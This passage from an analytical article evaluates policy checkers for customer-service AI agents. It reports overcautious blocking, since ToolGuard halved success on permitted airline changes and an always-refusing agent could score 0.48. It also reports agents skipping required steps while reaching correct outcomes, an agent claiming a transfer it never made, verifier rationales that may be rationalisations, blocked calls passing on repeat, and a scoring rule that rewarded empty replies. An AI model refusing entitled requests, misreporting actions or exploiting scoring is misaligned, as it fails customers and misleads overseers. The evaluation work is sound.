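PolicyGuide also adds about $0.34 to the agent's cost per retail conversation and $0.56 per telecom conversation. In retail, measured pass^1 rose from 0.800 to 0.809. If that rise is real at all, it would mean 90 more successes in 10,000 conversations, at about $38 each. In telecom, pass^1 rose from 0.384 to 0.866, so each additional success would cost about $1.16.

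### The cost of over-blocking

A checker can also stop an agent from giving customers help they are entitled to. ToolGuard, from another group, turns a policy into fixed code that checks each tool call before it runs. Kang and colleagues tested it on the airline tasks, which they divided into 24 where the agent must refuse a forbidden change and 26 where it must make a permitted one.

| Pass^1, airline | Must refuse | Must act | All tasks |
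|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 0.865 | 0.433 | 0.640 |
| ToolGuard | 0.969 | 0.212 | 0.575 |
| PolicyGuard | 1.000 | 0.442 | 0.710 |
| PolicyGuide | 0.979 | 0.587 | 0.775 |

ToolGuard made the agent better at refusing but halved its success on tasks that required it to act. One likely reason is that code can check only 14 of the airline policy's 43 requirements from the tool call alone. Most of the others depend on an earlier lookup or on what the customer said, and a strict check may reject a legitimate change because it can't find that evidence.

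Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often customers ask for something forbidden. Let q be the share of requests that the agent must refuse, L the cost of failing on one of those, and W the cost of failing a customer who is entitled to a change. ToolGuard is worth using if

0.104 × q × L > 0.221 × (1 − q) × W

where 0.104 and 0.221 are the changes in the table. If half of all requests are forbidden, L must be at least 2.1 times W. If only 5% are, which seems more realistic for an airline, L must be about 40 times W. An improper refund of a few hundred dollars might not meet that standard, but an improper dose of medicine would. The clinic would still have to count the harm to patients whom the checker wrongly turned away.

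A company that looked only at pass^4 would miss the harm ToolGuard did to customers by blocking permitted changes. On tasks where the agent must act, the pass^4 score with ToolGuard was 0.192, the same as with no checker, and the overall score rose from 0.460 to 0.520. The blocked changes were apparently ones that the agent made only on some attempts, which don't count towards pass^4.

An agent that refused every airline request could score up to 0.48 overall, because 24 of the 50 tasks call for a refusal. That is slightly better than GPT 5.4's pass^4 without a checker. PolicyGuide's results are more convincing because it improved scores both on the tasks that call for a refusal and on those that don't.

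### A verifier that can be wrong

PolicyGuide's verifier is a learned model because many of the conditions in the graph depend on interpreting language. Code can check whether an order has the status "delivered", but not whether "I suppose so, if there's no other way" counts as consent. In these tests, the verifier and the agent were the same model, so they may misread a customer in the same way.

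Kang and colleagues examined the 18 failures among PolicyGuide's 160 runs on the smaller telecom set. In ten, the verifier had told the agent to transfer the customer to a human even though the policy offered a repair. In the other eight, the agent said that a transfer was needed but never made it. The verifier runs only after customer messages and blocked calls, so it could not correct the missing transfer in time.

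The tested version of PolicyGuide mostly gives advice. If the agent tries to change a record without authorisation, the program blocks the first attempt and asks the verifier for a correction. It then stops blocking such changes until the customer's next message. When a test forced the agent to repeat blocked calls, all 182 repeats went through. The program did keep blocking transfers to a human. If the verifier breaks down, the conversation continues without it.

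The researchers chose this design so that a wrong verdict would not leave the agent stuck. A company could easily have the program block every unauthorised change, but this hard constraint would enforce the verifier's judgement rather than the policy itself, so the verifier's mistakes would lead to wrongful refusals. A fixed check would be safer for rules that code can test, such as a refund limit. Kang and colleagues say that PolicyGuide should not be the only control on high-stakes actions.

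### What the written audit explains

Each time it runs, the verifier writes an audit that lists the nodes it considered, the evidence for each and whether it judged the condition met. Suppose the clinic used PolicyGuide and its chatbot failed to ask about symptoms. The supervisor might find that the verifier had marked the question as answered and cited the patient's message "I feel fine". She would know which judgement to examine, and could rerun the verifier without that message to see whether the judgement changed.

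The saved position, the instruction and the list of authorised tools are reliable records of what the program did. The verifier's reasons are generated text, so they may be rationalisations, like any other model's stated reasons. They also explain only the verifier's instructions. If the audit shows that the verifier instructed the agent to ask about symptoms but the agent closed the case, the supervisor still doesn't know why.

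### Correct outcomes reached the wrong way

The benchmark checks mainly the final state, so two of PolicyGuide's authors wrote rules for the order of steps in the telecom policy and checked the 160 runs of each version against them.

| Version | Runs with a correct outcome | Of these, runs with every required step in order |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 79 | 28 (35%) |
| PolicyGuard | 88 | 21 (24%) |
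| Graph in the agent's own prompt | 78 | 63 (81%) |
| PolicyGuide | 142 | 90 (63%) |

PolicyGuide had the most runs that both succeeded and followed the procedure, but 52 of its successful runs broke the procedure. The researchers have not traced the causes of these breaches, even though the verifier wrote an audit each time it ran. The agent with the graph in its prompt followed the procedure more often when it succeeded, but it succeeded in far fewer runs. Those runs may have been on easier tasks with fewer steps to miss.

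A skipped diagnostic step matters little to a phone company if the customer's data works again, but the clinic's required questions are part of its service. A benchmark that scores only the outcome would pass a chatbot that gave a patient the right advice without asking about seizures, even though the same omission could be fatal for another patient.

### Faults in the tasks and the scoring

Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the simulated customer has several payment cards but no instruction about which to use, so the agent can fail by choosing a card other than the one in the reference solution. An agent choosing at random between two cards would pass a single attempt with probability 1/2 and four in a row with probability 1/16. On the six faulty airline tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 27.8% of attempts, compared with 95.1% on the 41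 tasks that needed no changes.

PolicyGuide's tests probably included most of these faulty tasks, which would lower the scores of all versions and could hide part of a real gain. But the faulty tasks don't explain most of the failures, because PolicyGuide failed at least once on 44 retail tasks and Yano and colleagues found only 12 faulty ones. The telecom tasks, where PolicyGuide gained most, don't have this problem because a program generates them and confirms that each has a solution.

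The scoring also favoured models that sometimes returned nothing. The benchmark treated empty replies and badly formatted tool calls as technical faults. It repeated each affected run up to three times, then left it out of the average. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, ended half of its airline runs with empty replies and still scored 93.3%. When Yano and colleagues counted such runs as failures, its score fell to 28.7%. The same correction changed no GPT-5.6 Sol score by more than about three points, so this scoring rule probably had little effect on GPT 5.4.

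The simulated customers also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues had people read sample conversations and found customer errors that made success impossible in 13% of airline, 12% of retail and 6% of telecom conversations. Kang and colleagues used the same model, GPT-4.1, to play the customer. If customer errors had ruined 13% of airline runs at random, no agent could have expected a pass^4 above 0.87⁴, or about 0.57. PolicyGuide scored 0.62, so the errors were either rarer in its tests or concentrated in certain tasks. If they were concentrated, some tasks that look too hard for the agent may fail only because of the simulated customer's errors.
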